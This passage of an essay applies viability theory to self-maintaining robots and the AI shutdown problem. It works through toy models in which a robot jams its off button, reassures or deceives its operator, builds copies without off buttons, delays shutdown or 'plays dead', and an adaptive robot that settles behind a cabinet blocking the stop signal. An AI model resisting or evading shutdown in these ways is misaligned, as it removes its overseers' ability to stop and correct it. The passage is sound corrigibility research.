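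The *invariance kernel* is the set of states from which every path stays in K. It is empty if the robot may take any of its actions. The first pass removes the states with charge 1, because one wrong action there takes the robot out of K, and three more passes remove those with charges 2, 3 and 4 in turn. If the robot takes only actions in its regulation map, all 7 states of the viability kernel become invariant. Aubin uses invariance mainly for systems without controls, where only disturbances vary.

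The *guaranteed kernel* combines the two. It is the set of states from which the agent can choose actions that keep it in K under every possible disturbance, responding to what has already happened but without foreseeing what comes next. The algorithm computes this set by deleting each state unless it has an action whose every possible result is still in the set.

Suppose a headwind can make any trip between dock and worksite use 2 units of charge instead of 1. The first pass again deletes the state of being at the worksite with charge 1. The second pass deletes the worksite with charge 2, because working leads to a deleted state and returning to the dock might drain the battery. The third pass deletes nothing, so 6 states remain.

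Losing just one more state makes the regulation map much more restrictive. Leaving the dock with charge 4 might bring the robot to the worksite with charge 2, which is no longer in the set, and leaving with less charge could bring it there with even less. The only permitted action at the dock is therefore to charge. A robot that starts at the worksite with charge 4 can work once and return to the dock, where it must then stay.

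This robot can maintain itself, but apart from that one piece of work it does nothing useful. The number of states in the kernel doesn't show this. The probability of a headwind doesn't matter either, since a headwind on one trip in a million has the same effect as a headwind on every second trip. A larger battery would fix the problem. With a maximum charge of 5, the robot could leave the dock again, and with 6 it could work at least once on every trip, whatever the wind.

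### An agent as a system with a budget

Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, makes the viability kernel part of the definition of an agent. On this account, a system is an agent only while its kernel is non-empty. A coarse description of the system must also stay stable while its details change, and its choices must affect the world outside it.

The kernel in this definition is budgeted. Each state includes a stock of some resource, and the system can take an action only if the stock is large enough for that action. The kernel is also guaranteed, since every outcome with nonzero probability must stay in the set. Tsiokos computes it by repeatedly deleting states and includes a computer-checked proof that a procedure of this type ends with the largest set that it leaves unchanged.

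To find out when such an agent exists, Tsiokos simulated a system that moves around a ring. Noise can damage the system, and a repair action always undoes the damage if the system has enough budget for it. A state counted as safe if the system was undamaged and had at least 1 unit of budget. The simulation covered an 8 × 8 grid of settings. The probability of damage ranged from 0 to 0.7, and the budget used per repair ranged from 0 to 7 units.

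The kernel ranged in size from 56 states to none. Tsiokos also measured *empowerment*, the amount of information that the system's choice of actions can carry about its later position. For sequences of two actions, median empowerment over the kernel ranged from 0 to 2.32 bits, the upper figure being about what a reliable choice among five positions would give. Kernel size and median empowerment fell to zero along the same boundary, partly because Tsiokos sets empowerment to zero wherever the kernel is empty.

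Under Tsiokos's definitions, the size of the kernel can depend on whether there is any noise and on how much of the budget a repair uses, but not on how much noise there is. Any outcome with a probability above zero counts in full, so a 10% chance of damage rules out the same actions as a 70% chance. For the kernel, the definitions therefore don't support Tsiokos's account of a gradual contest between noise and repair, in which the agent disappears once noise causes damage faster than its budget allows it to make repairs.

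The definition also strictly limits what the agent may do. Any action that risks damage could take the system out of the safe set, so under noise the system can stay in the kernel only through actions that rule out damage, such as repair. It ends up much like the robot that never leaves its dock. The empowerment figures don't reflect this limit because they include every sequence of actions that the starting budget allows, including those that might take the system out of the kernel.

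Tsiokos acknowledges that the every-outcome standard is conservative and suggests that a standard that accounts for the degree of risk may suit some applications better. The paper also lists as limits that the simulated world is a toy, the results depend on which variables count as outside the agent, the set of actions is assumed in advance, and the budget is a bookkeeping device with no particular physical meaning. Tsiokos makes no claim about goals or consciousness and notes that a system with high empowerment could still be aimless.

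Requiring an agent to have a non-empty kernel also excludes systems that can keep going for a long time but not forever. If the robot has no dock and starts at the worksite with a full battery, its kernel is empty because it must eventually run down, but it can still work three times before its charge gets too low for another action. A space probe with a fixed supply of fuel can run for years with an empty kernel. It seems odd to deny that such machines are agents while they are still running. The kernel is better understood as a test of whether a system can sustain itself indefinitely than of whether it is an agent.

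### Choosing among permitted actions

A kernel narrows an agent's choices but often leaves more than one. With no wind, the robot can follow a five-step cycle that stays in the kernel: charge twice, travel to the worksite, work once and travel home. No cycle gives it more work per step. It can also sit at the dock with charge 4 and keep charging forever. Both courses are viable, and the definition of the kernel doesn't rank them.

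Aubin proposes several rules for choosing among viable controls. *Slow* solutions use the smallest control that keeps the system viable. *Heavy* solutions change the control as little as possible, so the system carries on as before until it must change. A robot following the heavy rule, starting at the worksite with charge 4, would work twice, travel home when it had no other option, and start charging. It would then never stop charging, because no later state would force a change. The heavy rule is therefore a bad one for this robot, though inertia may be a reasonable model of some organisms and institutions.

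A designer who wants useful work therefore has to add a goal, for instance by letting the robot maximize its output using only the actions in the regulation map. The robot then can't take a forbidden action, however much output it would gain. By contrast, the can-collecting robot in Sutton and Barto's textbook is only penalized for running out of charge, so it may risk a flat battery if enough cans are at stake. The added goal does bring back the earlier arguments about goals and shutdown, because those arguments apply to whatever the agent maximizes within its limits.

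### Outside the kernel

From a state in K but outside the kernel, every path eventually leaves K. The system cannot return to the kernel without first leaving K, because any state from which it could would itself be in the kernel. The regulation map has no entry for these states, so an agent that acts only on the map has no instructions there.

An agent that cannot stay in K forever can still try to stay there as long as possible. Aubin defines a state's *exit time* as the moment when a path from it leaves K, and the kernel is the set of states from which that time can be infinite. When K has no viable states, *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* picks out the states with the longest "life expectation". For the robot without a dock, that state is the worksite with charge 4.

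Maximizing the time an agent is guaranteed to last is not always sensible. Suppose the robot is at the worksite with charge 2 and there may be a headwind. If it works, it will certainly last one more step and fail on the step after. If it travels, it may fail at once, but on a calm day it reaches the dock and can keep going forever. The rule tells it to work even if headwinds are very rare, though most people would want it to travel. A designer needs probabilities to justify that choice, and the guaranteed kernel leaves them out.

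Aubin and colleagues also discuss restoring viability by altering the dynamics, relaxing the constraints, or moving the state with a sudden outside push. For a robot stranded at the worksite with charge 1, this could mean a low-power mode, a lower minimum charge, or a person who carries it to the dock. The mathematics is the same whoever makes the change, so the designer of a machine meant to stay under human control would have to specify which of these changes it may make by itself.

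### The cost of computing a kernel

Eight states can be listed, but real machines have positions, speeds and temperatures that vary continuously. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) explains that the general form of the deletion algorithm then requires operations on arbitrary sets, which a computer cannot carry out. The usual solution is to lay a grid over the states and run the algorithm on the grid points. An action rarely leads exactly to one of these points, so the method first enlarges the set of possible results to include at least one grid point.

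The grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points for each variable, four variables give 100 million points and six give a trillion. A robot arm with six joints has an angle and a speed for each joint, so its grid has 12 variables and 10²⁴ points. Aubin places the practical difficulties above four or five dimensions. Storing the regulation map takes even more memory because it covers actions as well as states. Simulating paths from each starting point needs less memory but far more time.

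Replacing continuous time with discrete steps can also change the viability kernel. Aubin's example is the logistic equation x′ = rx(1 − x), a standard model of population growth. A population that starts between 0 and 1 stays there for every growth rate r ≥ 0, so its viability kernel is the whole interval. The usual discrete version sets the next value to rx(1 − x), and with r = 5 it takes 0.5 to 1.25. For r above 4, its kernel is a Cantor set, an infinite set of points that contains no interval. Aubin distinguishes this version from a proper discretization, which follows the continuous system over short steps and whose kernel, under suitable conditions, approaches the continuous system's kernel as the steps shrink.

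For larger systems, engineers approximate the kernel. *VBOC* (2023), for example, uses optimal control to learn the kernel's boundary for robot arms. An estimate that is too small rules out some work the robot could do safely, but one that is too large is more dangerous, because the robot may enter a state that its controller classes as safe even though failure is already unavoidable.

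## Three ways to write shutdown into a viability specification

Without an off button, the five-level robot has a viability kernel of 7 states. With the button back in the model, the robot has 16 running states with a charge of at least 1, one for each combination of four charge levels, two places and two button conditions (working or jammed).

The designer has to decide which states with the robot off belong in the constraint set K. Pressing the shutdown button counts as a disturbance here because the person chooses it, not the robot. The relevant set is therefore the guaranteed kernel, the states from which the robot can stay in K whatever the person does.

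### Off as a failure

A designer who wants a machine to stay operational might leave every off state out of K. The robot must then stay on and charged, even if somebody presses the shutdown button.

If the button is already jammed, pressing it does nothing, so the problem is the same as before. Seven of the eight jammed states survive, all except the worksite with charge 1.

If the button works, a press may follow any work, travel or charging, and the robot would then fail. Only jamming rules this out. It uses 1 charge, so the robot needs enough left over to reach one of the seven surviving jammed states:

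| State with a working button | State after jamming | In the kernel? |
|---|---|---|
| Worksite, charge 1 | Charge 0 | No |
| Worksite, charge 2 | Worksite, charge 1, which is doomed | No |
| Worksite, charge 3 | Worksite, charge 2 | Yes |
| Worksite, charge 4 | Worksite, charge 3 | Yes |
| Dock, charge 1 | Charge 0 | No |
| Dock, charge 2 | Dock, charge 1 | Yes |
| Dock, charge 3 | Dock, charge 2 | Yes |
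| Dock, charge 4 | Dock, charge 3 | Yes |

The deletion algorithm takes three passes. The first removes the worksite with charge 1, whether or not the button is jammed, and the dock with charge 1 and a working button. The second removes the worksite with charge 2 and a working button, and the third removes nothing. Five states with a working button remain, and in each, jamming the button is the only permitted action.

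The robot jams the button because the designer wrote a rule that no robot with a working button can be sure of keeping. This result doesn't depend on instrumental convergence, since the robot has no cans to collect and no long-term plan. As with the headwind, the probability of a press makes no difference, so the robot behaves the same way whether the operator presses the button every day or promises to press it only in an emergency.

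The designer could avoid this by leaving the button press out of the model. The robot would then work and recharge as before, and stop when somebody pressed the button. But this works only while the robot doesn't know what the button does, which the designer shouldn't rely on if the robot can learn.

### Off as acceptable

Suppose K includes all the off states. A press then takes the robot from one acceptable state to another, so the robot can safely leave the button alone. All seven ordinary states remain viable whether the button works or is jammed. The regulation map allows every action it allowed before the button was added, and it also allows jamming in the five states where enough charge would remain.

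The robot may jam the button but doesn't have to, so whatever secondary goal the designer adds will decide. Suppose the goal is to be active for as many of the next 100 steps as possible, and that the person presses with a probability of 1 in 10 after each action. If the robot leaves the button alone, its expected number of active steps is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹⁹ = (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰)/0.1 ≈ 10.

If the robot spends the first step jamming the button, it has 99 left. The difference in useful work is about as large. Starting at the dock with a full battery and following its five-step cycle, the robot works about 2.2 times on average if it doesn't jam the button and 20 times if it does. Jamming takes only one step, so it increases the expected number of active steps whenever the chance of a press is above about 1 in 5,000 per step.

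This specification does not require the system to resist shutdown. A secondary goal that rewards work favors jamming the button, but a different one, such as saving electricity, would favor leaving it alone. This brings back the earlier question of what most goals favor.

Whether a machine accepts shutdown may also depend on what the button does to it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes a toy model in which a robot decides which of two buttons to keep enabled, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. The robot's objective is to preserve people's power to pursue their own goals. For a range of button-press probabilities, it keeps the pause button and disables the destroy button. Designers therefore can't infer that a machine will accept being destroyed from evidence that it accepts being paused.

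Letting the robot switch itself off creates a further problem. All 16 running states then belong to the kernel, including the worksite with charge 1, because the robot can always switch off before its battery runs out. It can therefore satisfy the specification from any state by switching off immediately. Unless the designer adds a secondary goal, the robot may never leave its dock.

### Off only on command, with a working button

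Alternatively, K can contain only the running states with a working button and a charge of at least 1, plus the off states that the robot entered after a command. The state must then record whether a command came.

The robot now leaves K if it engages in jamming or switches itself off without a command. A button press leads to an acceptable state. Working, traveling and charging affect the battery as they did before, so the algorithm deletes only the state where the robot is at the worksite with charge 1. The 7 ordinary states remain, with their original regulation map.

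| Rule for being off | Running states in the kernel | Jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Off is a failure | 12, of which 5 have a working button | Required |
| Off is acceptable | 14, of which 7 have a working button | Permitted |
| Off only on command, and the button must work | 7, all with a working button | Forbidden |

In this small world, the working-button rule passes all five tests. The robot keeps itself charged and can work once every five steps. It stops on command, but this is built into the model, where pressing the button cuts the power directly. It cannot jam the button, no matter how much more work it could do as a result, and jamming is the only way it could influence the command or damage the channel.

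*Human Control* proposes the same kind of design for richer settings. The agent maximizes any reward the designer likes, subject to three constraints: obedience, vigilance and caution. Obedience has the definition

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

where H = 0 means that the human requests shutdown and S = 0 means that the agent and any subagents have shut down. The "do" means that the request is put in by hand, whether or not the agent's conduct would have led to one. The paper contrasts this with a weaker condition, that a request and a still-running agent never occur together. An agent can meet the weaker condition by making sure that no request ever comes. The robot's guaranteed kernel is of the stronger kind, since it allows for a press after every action, however unlikely.

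### Influence that leaves the button intact

The working-button rule protects only the button, but shutdown also depends on what the person knows and whether they are willing to press it. Suppose the robot can also reassure the operator, which uses 1 charge and cuts the chance of a press at each later step from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. The button still works, so the rule permits this wherever the robot has charge to spare. If the robot reassures the operator first, it will be active for an average of about 62 of the remaining 99 steps, compared with about 10 if it doesn't. A robot whose goal is to be active will therefore reassure the operator, whether or not the reassurance is true.

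The same thing could happen with a chatbot. In the running example of *Human Control*, developers train a chatbot to maximize the time a person spends talking to it, and the chatbot can shape the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop.

One remedy is to have the specification require honesty as well as access to the off switch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent separate scores for preserving that access and for telling the truth. The truthfulness score is +1 if every message the agent sends is true and −1 otherwise. This would stop the robot from lying to its operator. But an agent that sends no messages also scores +1, so it could notice a dangerous fault and not report it.

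The vigilance constraint in *Human Control* is broader. It requires that the person request shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the agent continue has a worse expected outcome than stopping it. *Human Control* argues that a cautious agent which ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information. The agent could still manipulate people about other things, for instance by curing cancer while talking its users into giving it more computing power. Checking vigilance also requires knowing what the person values. If the designer had a correct formula for that, the agent could maximize it, and instructions would be much less useful.

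An agent can also make itself too useful to switch off. Suppose the robot takes over the pumps that keep the worksite dry, and nobody else knows how to run them. The operator has a working shutdown button and accurate information, but reasonably decides not to press it. The caution constraint prevents this by requiring that the expected outcome of shutting the agent down never falls below a neutral baseline. In viability terms, K would have to cover the pumps as well as the robot.

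### Copies and successors

The robot's state describes only that robot. If it could build a second robot without an off button, again using 1 charge, it could do so in the same five states that allowed jamming. The first robot would still stop as soon as the operator pressed its button, but the second would keep working. The state would stay in K throughout.

A seemingly obvious repair is to expand the state to include every machine the robot builds and require a working button on each. Two robots with 16 running states each have 256 combinations, and five have about a million. The problem is still finite as long as the designer knows in advance what kinds of machine the robot can build.

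No general method works for arbitrary successors. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that an attacker has modified in an unknown way, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes running, which no algorithm can answer in every case. An agent could run some program and resist shutdown only if the program finishes, so an algorithm that could always predict whether the agent will resist would also solve the halting problem.

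This is consistent with the deletion algorithm, which needs a finite list of states and known dynamics. Nayebi also shows that checking an agent over a fixed, finite number of steps is tractable. A designer could therefore certify a successor for its next thousand steps and then check it again, but only if the successor submits to the next check.

### Shutdown as a target

So far, pressing the button has cut the power at once. Many machines need to wind down first, so suppose the command is for the robot to return to the dock and switch off there. Being off at the dock is then a target, and the designer might require the robot to reach it once the command arrives.

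The robot can reach the off state from each of its seven kernel states. It needs one step from the dock and two from the worksite, one to travel and one to switch off. All seven states therefore belong to the capture basin, the set of states from which the robot can reach the target in finite time.

But "in finite time" sets no deadline. The robot could complete a thousand more work cycles before switching off and still meet the definition. If it chooses one step at a time and checks only that the target remains within reach, it can pass the check at every step and never switch off. The viability kernel with target is looser still, since it explicitly allows a robot to stay in K forever without reaching the target.

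*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a similar "procrastination paradox". An agent can either tap all of a reservoir now or maintain it for another step. If the agent believes its future is infinite, it keeps maintaining the reservoir and never taps it.

Aubin's stricter concept, the *absorption basin*, contains the states from which every path reaches the target in finite time. If the robot is allowed to keep working, none of its running states are in this basin, because at least one path from each state never reaches the target.

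The usual fix is to set a deadline. Chapel and Deffuant define J(x) in *Inner and Outer Capture Basin Approximation with Support Vector Machines* as the minimal time a system needs to reach the target from state x without leaving K. The ordinary capture basin contains the states where J(x) is finite, and the basin with deadline n contains those where J(x) ≤ n. In one of their examples, a boat must reach an island in a river before time 7. Adding a countdown to the state turns a problem with a deadline into an ordinary viability problem, where running out of time counts as leaving K.

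If the countdown is two steps from the command, a robot at the worksite must travel to the dock immediately and then switch off, while a robot already at the dock can charge once first. With a countdown of four steps, a robot at the worksite with a full battery could work twice more before travelling. The designer can remove this freedom by setting each deadline to J(x), the shortest possible time to shutdown.

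Uncertain travel times limit how short a deadline can usefully be. If a trip may take up to three steps, the robot at the worksite can only guarantee that it will be off within four. If the trip takes one step, the robot arrives with two steps to spare, and the deadline alone doesn't determine what it does with them. If the designer sets a shorter deadline, the worksite drops out of the guaranteed set and the robot can't go to work.

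A target also doesn't constrain what the system does after reaching it. Aubin defines the regulation map only for states outside the target, because the requirement to stay in K ends when the system arrives. A robot that switched off for one step and then started again would have reached its target. The designer therefore has to add that the robot cannot leave the off state, or make K apply after arrival too.

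A more capable agent with a shutdown target can do a lot before it shuts down. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers AI systems whose goal is to be shut down, and warns that such a system might delay to arrange conditions that make success more certain. It might also create other powerful AI systems first, to make sure that it had really shut down. A deadline limits the delay but not the creation of other systems, because an agent can start a copy and still switch itself off on time.

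### What to do about a broken button

Suppose a falling box breaks the robot's button. Through no fault of its own, the robot is now outside K, where the regulation map specifies no action, not even repairing the button, reporting the damage or stopping work. If the robot falls back on its secondary goal, it will keep working and the operator will have no way to stop it. This fails the fourth test, which requires the agent to keep the shutdown channel working.

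The designer could let K include broken-button states and give the robot two steps to repair the button. But then, if its battery allowed, the robot could break the button itself, work for one step, repair it and start again. The operator's press would have an effect after only one step in three. Preventing this requires a state that records what broke the button and a rule that treats damage by the robot differently from an accident. The rule is easy to write when a falling box breaks the button, but harder when the robot allows the damage, for example when a cable fails that it could have replaced last week.

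Nayebi's score for switch access has a related problem. It subtracts the absolute change, from before the agent's action to after it, in the agent's estimate of the probability that the switch works, so repairing a broken switch lowers the score, as breaking a working one does. Thorstad excludes repair and the preservation of safety measures from his version of the shutdown problem. That omission would be hard to justify for a self-maintaining machine, since repair is much of its purpose.

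### When the button can fail by itself

Real buttons sometimes fail, and this is a serious problem for the working-button rule. Suppose the button has a 0.001 chance of breaking on each step, whatever the robot does. Every running state can then lead out of K on the next step, so the algorithm deletes all of them on its first pass. The guaranteed kernel contains only states in which the robot is already off after a command.

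The natural response is to accept a small risk. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, define a *stochastic viability kernel*, the set of states from which some policy keeps the system within its constraints for a fixed number of steps with probability at least β. They compute it by working backward from the last step. Let V(t, x) be the best achievable probability of staying in K from time t until the final time T. At the end, V(T, x) is 1 if x is in K and 0 otherwise. Before that,

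V(t, x) = max over u of E[V(t + 1, next state)]

for x in K, and V(t, x) = 0 outside it. This is the form the calculation takes when K itself doesn't vary at random. The kernel contains the states where V is at least β. At β = 1, with every disturbance having some positive probability and only finitely many sequences of them, it is the guaranteed kernel for that length of time.

A small risk at each step can add up quickly. In Doyen and De Lara's example, a system must stay in K = {−1, 0, 1}, and its controller moves it one unit up or down on each step. A disturbance also pushes it one unit up or down, each with probability 1%. From 0, the system leaves K if the push is in the same direction as the controller's move, which has a 1% chance. Doyen and De Lara put the chance of staying in K for 40 steps at about 67%, but their equation for state 0 appears to swap the two possible next positions.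 Under the dynamics they state, the system is at 0 only about every other step, so its chance is close to 0.99²⁰, or 82%, and its risk of leaving K is nearly one in five.

Now apply this to the robot, with a requirement of 95% over 100 steps. If nobody presses the button in that time, the chance that it keeps working throughout is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%. That is not enough. To reach 95%, the robot must reduce the chance f of a fault on each step until (1 − f)¹⁰⁰ ≥ 0.95, which gives

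f ≤ 1 − 0.95^(1/100) ≈ 0.0005.

So the robot has to roughly halve the fault rate. Cleaning the contacts or fitting a spare button would be welcome ways to do this. But people also cause faults, so the robot might fit a locked cover to keep visitors from damaging the button. That cover could also keep the operator from reaching the button, and K as written would permit it because K requires only that the button work.

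The required effort grows with the time covered. Over 10,000 steps, a 95% requirement allows a fault rate of only about 5 in a million per step. Over an infinite future, no constant positive rate is low enough. A capable agent under such a requirement would have a reason to keep acquiring parts, guards and control over the building to protect its own off switch, which is another case of instrumental convergence.

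A robot that could get the operator to switch it off early would also meet the requirement, and more easily than by improving the button. Once the robot is off after a command, a button fault no longer matters, and it remains in K for the rest of the 100 steps. At a fault rate of 0.001, the chance that the button works stays above 95% for 51 steps, so being switched off by then would be enough. The rule therefore gives the robot a reason to provoke a press, which the third test forbids. The designer could remove this advantage by counting only the steps on which the robot is running, but would then have to choose another standard for runs of different lengths.

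### A slightly different world

All these calculations assume the model is correct. Turriff and Broucke call viability kernels "inherently fragile" in *A Method to Construct Viability Kernels for Nonlinear Control Systems*. The faulty button is an extreme case, because changing the fault rate from 0 to any positive value removed every running state from the kernel. But a robot whose kernel has vanished doesn't necessarily start resisting shutdown. It is a separate question whether a policy that yields to shutdown in one world still yields in a similar one.

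*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* proves two results about this. The first concerns agents that nearly maximize a known reward, and it treats shutdown as a set of states that the agent cannot leave. If every policy within ε of the best possible reward reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average, then in any sufficiently similar world, every policy within ε/2 of the best reaches it in at most N + 1. This holds as long as the shutdown states in the new world are clearly separate from all the others.

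"Similar" here has a precise meaning. Two states are close if each action earns nearly the same reward in both and leads to states that are themselves close. The distance between states s and s′ is

d(s, s′) = max over actions a of { c_R · |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + c_T · W(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) }.

R is the reward, and P gives the probabilities of the next states. W measures how far probability must move, using the same distance d, to turn one set of outcomes into the other. The constants c_R and c_T weight the rewards and the later outcomes. Two worlds are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other.

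For example, if the robot's operator presses the button with a probability of 1 in 10 after each action, every policy permitted by the working-button rule runs for 10 steps on average, so N is 10. In a sufficiently similar world with a separate off state, nearly optimal policies would run for at most 11.

The result fails without the separation condition. Suppose the new world has a standby state that is almost the same as being off, except that the robot can choose an action with a tiny chance of waking it on each step. If every route that used to lead to shutdown now leads to standby, the two worlds can be as close as one likes, yet no nearly optimal policy ever shuts down. With a chance of one in a million per step, the robot waits a million steps on average before it returns to work. The paper calls this "playing dead" and notes that researchers have seen similar behavior in digital organisms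 evolving on computers. Sleep modes are common in real machines, so a designer would have to check specifically for this behavior.

The second result concerns an agent with a fixed policy, such as a language model whose training is over. The states are the model's internal representations of its inputs, together with facts about the world that it cannot see. The result bounds how fast the probability of eventually shutting down can fall as the world changes. For small enough changes, the fall is less than the size of the change multiplied by

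(1/(1 − λ)) · (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) · (number of shutdown states).

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities among the states from which the agent might still reach shutdown. A larger λ means the agent leaves those states more slowly. For the robot facing a 1 in 10 chance of a press, λ is 0.9, and with a single off state the multiplier is 10 × 11 = 110. If the chance of a press is 1 in 100, λ is 0.99 and the multiplier rises to 100 × 101 = 10,100. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for an agent that people rarely switch off.

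The bound can also be very loose. Suppose the chance of a press in one state falls from 10% to 9.9%. This counts as a change of 0.002, because one probability falls by 0.001 and another rises by the same amount. If a change of that size is small enough for the theorem to apply, the bound allows the probability of eventual shutdown to drop by up to 22 percentage points. The true drop is zero, because a robot that faces some chance of a press on every step will eventually be off.

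The word "eventually" is a more serious limitation than the loose bound, and the paper acknowledges it. An agent can resist shutdown for a long time and still count as safe if it shuts down in the end. Any world counts as safe if every step carries even a one-in-a-billion chance of shutdown. The definition could exclude agents that leave copies running, but the paper notes that subagents may be hard to count in practice. A guarantee that covers only small changes is also less useful for more capable language models, because they are better at telling a test from real use and so their internal representations of the two are further apart.

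## Ultrastable systems: adapting by random change until the variables settle

To compute a viability kernel, a designer needs a list of states and a model of what each action does to them. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby studied machines that keep their variables in range without such a model. When a variable goes out of range, these machines change their own settings at random and keep the first settings that bring it back.

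In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) wanted to explain how a brain made of ordinary physical parts comes to behave in ways that suit its surroundings. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may spit at it, dab at it or walk almost into it. Later it sits close enough to keep warm without getting burned. Ashby looked for a mechanism that would produce this improvement even though no part of the kitten contained the right response in advance.

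### Two feedback loops

An *essential variable* is a quantity that must stay within limits if the system is to survive, such as body temperature. An *ultrastable system* keeps its essential variables within their limits with two feedback loops. The fast loop acts on the world all the time, as when a kitten feels heat and moves. The slow loop acts only when an essential variable goes outside its limits, and it changes the internal settings that determine how the fast loop responds. A 1960 definition, quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System*, describes the slow loop as "working intermittently and at a much slower order of speed".

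The fast loop moves the state x at the rate x′ = f(x, s), where s is the current setting. The setting stays the same while x is within its limits and jumps to another value when x reaches one. The jumps stop when the path from the current state no longer reaches a limit. The system has then found a path that stays in K, but it has not computed a viability kernel and has no information about other starting points.

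Ashby compares an ultrastable system with an ordinary autopilot. If somebody connects an ordinary autopilot to the wing flaps the wrong way round, it increases any small roll until the plane turns over. An ultrastable autopilot would also increase the roll at first. Once the roll passed a limit, the autopilot's settings would start to change, and they would keep changing until one brought the plane level.

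### The homeostat

Ashby completed a machine of this kind, the homeostat, in 1948. It consisted of four identical units built from Royal Air Force bomb control equipment:

| Part of each unit | What it does |
|---|---|
| Pivoted magnet | Its angle from the center is the variable to keep in range |
| Wire dipping into a trough of water | Picks up a voltage that depends on the magnet's angle |
| Valve (a vacuum tube) | Turns the voltage into an output current roughly proportional to the angle |
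| Four coils | Push the magnet, using currents from the other three units and from the unit itself |
| Commutators and potentiometers | Set the direction and strength of each incoming current by hand |
| Stepping switch | Can replace hand settings with values from one of 25 positions |
| Relay | Makes the switch step when the magnet is more than about 45° from the center |

The magnets, currents and coils form the fast loop. Moving one magnet changes the currents to all the others, which then move and change the currents again. Depending on the settings, the four magnets either return to the center when pushed or swing away faster and faster.

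The relay and the stepping switch form the slow loop. Ashby took the values on the switches from a published table of random numbers, so that nobody had chosen them to suit any task. Four switches with 25 positions each give 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. A separate device let the switches step only every two or three seconds, because it takes time to see whether a new setting works.

In one experiment a single unit fed its output back to itself, and the operator reversed the connection. The current that had pushed the magnet toward the center now pushed it away. When the magnet passed its limit, the switch moved to a new position, and this first change happened to restore stability. When the operator reversed the connection again, three positions failed before a fourth worked.

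With three units connected in a ring, the operator reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 3. The machine settled again only after its switch had reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, which compensated for the change.

Ashby also tied two of the machine's magnets together with a light glass fiber so that they had to move as one, which he had not thought of doing when he built it. The machine became unstable, stepped through new settings and settled. When he removed the fiber, it became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fiber in place. An ultrastable system adapts to whatever acts on it, without distinguishing a fault from something a person has done deliberately.

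### Search time

Random search works for four magnets, but Ashby calculated that it would be hopeless for a brain if every part had to come right at once. Suppose there are N variables and each has a probability p of settling on any trial. The average number of trials depends on how they settle:

| How the variables settle | Average trials | With N = 20 and p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| All on the same trial | 1/pᴺ | 1,048,576 |
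| One after another, each staying settled | N/p | 40 |
| Separately, at the same time | On the order of 1/p | About 6 |

The formula in the last row gives 2 trials, the average for a single variable, but the slowest of 20 variables takes about six.

A large system can settle much faster if it keeps partial successes. Crystals can form because their billions of molecules don't all have to be in the right place at once. In the homeostat, by contrast, a change in one unit can upset the other three, and when the machine adapts to a second environment, it usually loses its adaptation to the first. Ashby therefore proposed dividing a large system into parts that affect one another only some of the time. Completely separate parts would settle fastest, but they could not coordinate, as an animal's limbs have to.

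### A system that does not look ahead

An ultrastable system is an attractive design for a robot that must allow shutdown, because it has no model of its future and no stored goal of surviving. Thornley's First Theorem does not apply to an ultrastable robot, because the robot makes no predictions about its next step. It also would not jam its shutdown button in advance, as the five-level robot did when its designer counted being off as a failure, because it changes nothing until a variable has left its limits.

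Ashby treated this lack of foresight as a weakness. If the magnets released a powerful spring on reaching a certain position, and the spring dragged them away from the center, the homeostat would do nothing to avoid that position. Living things can fail in the same way, like a pike that chases minnows into a sheet of glass, and hunters and trappers rely on such failures. The same weakness is useful to a person holding an off switch, because a system without foresight does nothing to avoid being switched off.

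The limits themselves could be considered a purpose. Šekrst (2026), in *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition*, argues that essential variables act as internal norms, since crossing a threshold makes the system reorganize regardless of what is happening outside it. On that view, even a homeostat has a standard of its own, but the standard applies to the angle of a magnet or the temperature of a motor, not to buttons or operators. Whether the system comes to interfere with its operators depends on what they do to those variables.

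### Settings that block interruption

An experiment by Ashby shows how interference could begin. He connected two units so that unit 1 affected unit 2 through unit 2's stepping switch. The operator repeatedly pushed magnet 1 through the same angle, and each time this carried magnet 2 past its limit, the switch stepped. After the fourth step, the push barely moved magnet 2, so the switch stayed at the first setting where the operator's push had little effect on magnet 2. Ashby compared this to habituation, the weakening of an animal's response to a repeated stimulus.

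Ashby also discussed an experiment in which the psychologist Mowrer put a rat on an electrified grid with a pedal that turned off the shocks. The rat jumped, squealed and thrashed about until it happened to press the pedal, and after the tenth trial it usually went straight to it. He argued that an ultrastable system would go through the same changes, because only a connection that led to the pedal would bring its variables back into range.

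The shocks could instead be interruptions, meaning authorized shutdowns after which the operator switches the machine back on. In this version, the robot must keep its motors warm, but they cool below their limit whenever it is off. A dial with ten settings determines the robot's route and where it waits between jobs. After each interruption, the cold motors make the dial jump to a random setting, possibly the same one, and the robot warms up again. The stop signal always reaches the robot under nine of the settings, but under the tenth the robot waits behind a steel cabinet that blocks the signal.

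The operator sends a stop signal every 20 steps. Each interruption gives the dial a 1 in 10 chance of landing on the tenth setting, so it takes ten interruptions on average, or

20 × 10 = 200 steps.

After that, no signal arrives, the motors stay warm and the dial never moves again. If the dial turned through its settings in a fixed order, as the homeostat's switches did, it would take an average of 100 steps to settle when started from one of the other nine settings.

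This robot fails two tests, because it influences whether the command comes and doesn't keep the shutdown channel working. It also meets the definition of self-preservation, which doesn't depend on motive. Yet nothing in the robot represents the operator, the signal or the cabinet's effect on radio waves, and its circuits contain only a temperature limit, not a goal of staying on.

### When this happens

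The result depends on four conditions:

1. An interruption takes an essential variable past the limit that triggers a change.
2. The system runs again afterwards and keeps the new setting.
3. At least one available setting blocks interruptions and also keeps the essential variables in range the rest of the time.
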